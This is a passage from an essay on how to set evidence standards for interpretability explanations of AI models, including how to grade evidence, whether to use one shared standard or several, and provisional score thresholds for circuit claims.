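Interpretability researchers could use a similar scale, rating a claim about a circuit "moderate" if, for example, ablation supports it on new inputs but no outside group has repeated the work. It would be difficult to decide what rating each kind of evidence should start with. Medical researchers could rank randomised trials above observational studies because they understood how randomisation guards against certain biases. Activation patching has no comparable guarantee, as the dispute over dormant pathways showed. To rank their methods, interpretability researchers would need to know more about when each one fails.

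### One standard, several, or none yet

A single standard would make results comparable and stop authors from choosing whichever test makes their explanation look best. This is a strong argument for a shared standard within one research task, and MIB shows that it can work. The argument is much weaker across all purposes, because a refused applicant needs a different test from a laboratory that claims to have found a mechanism.

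Having several standards avoids this, but a developer could then pick the one it expects to pass. Räz hopes that researchers can identify a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers. Until they do, one safeguard would be to let whoever relies on the explanation choose the standard before anyone sees the results. A bank that buys a credit model could specify the behaviours, tests and pass marks in the contract. Loan applicants don't have that bargaining power, so a regulator would have to choose for them.

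Standards should not yet require explanations to use neurons, features or circuits, because a premature rule about what explanations must contain could direct years of work towards the wrong units. But lenders and developers are already giving explanations, and waiting to set any common standard effectively leaves each author to decide what is good enough. Disclosure rules are also much less likely to entrench a mistake. *Position* answers the charge that they are premature by arguing that they only require researchers to state what their own experiments already assume.

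The best course is therefore to adopt several standards for different purposes, with common rules for reporting. Regulators could already require tests of statements about single decisions. Researchers could adopt the procedure of Barez and colleagues with provisional thresholds, and revise these as they learn which scores go with explanations that later fail. Someone would have to record the failures. If circuits that score 0.8 regularly fail on new inputs and those that score 0.95 rarely do, researchers would have a reason for their threshold beyond having agreed on it.
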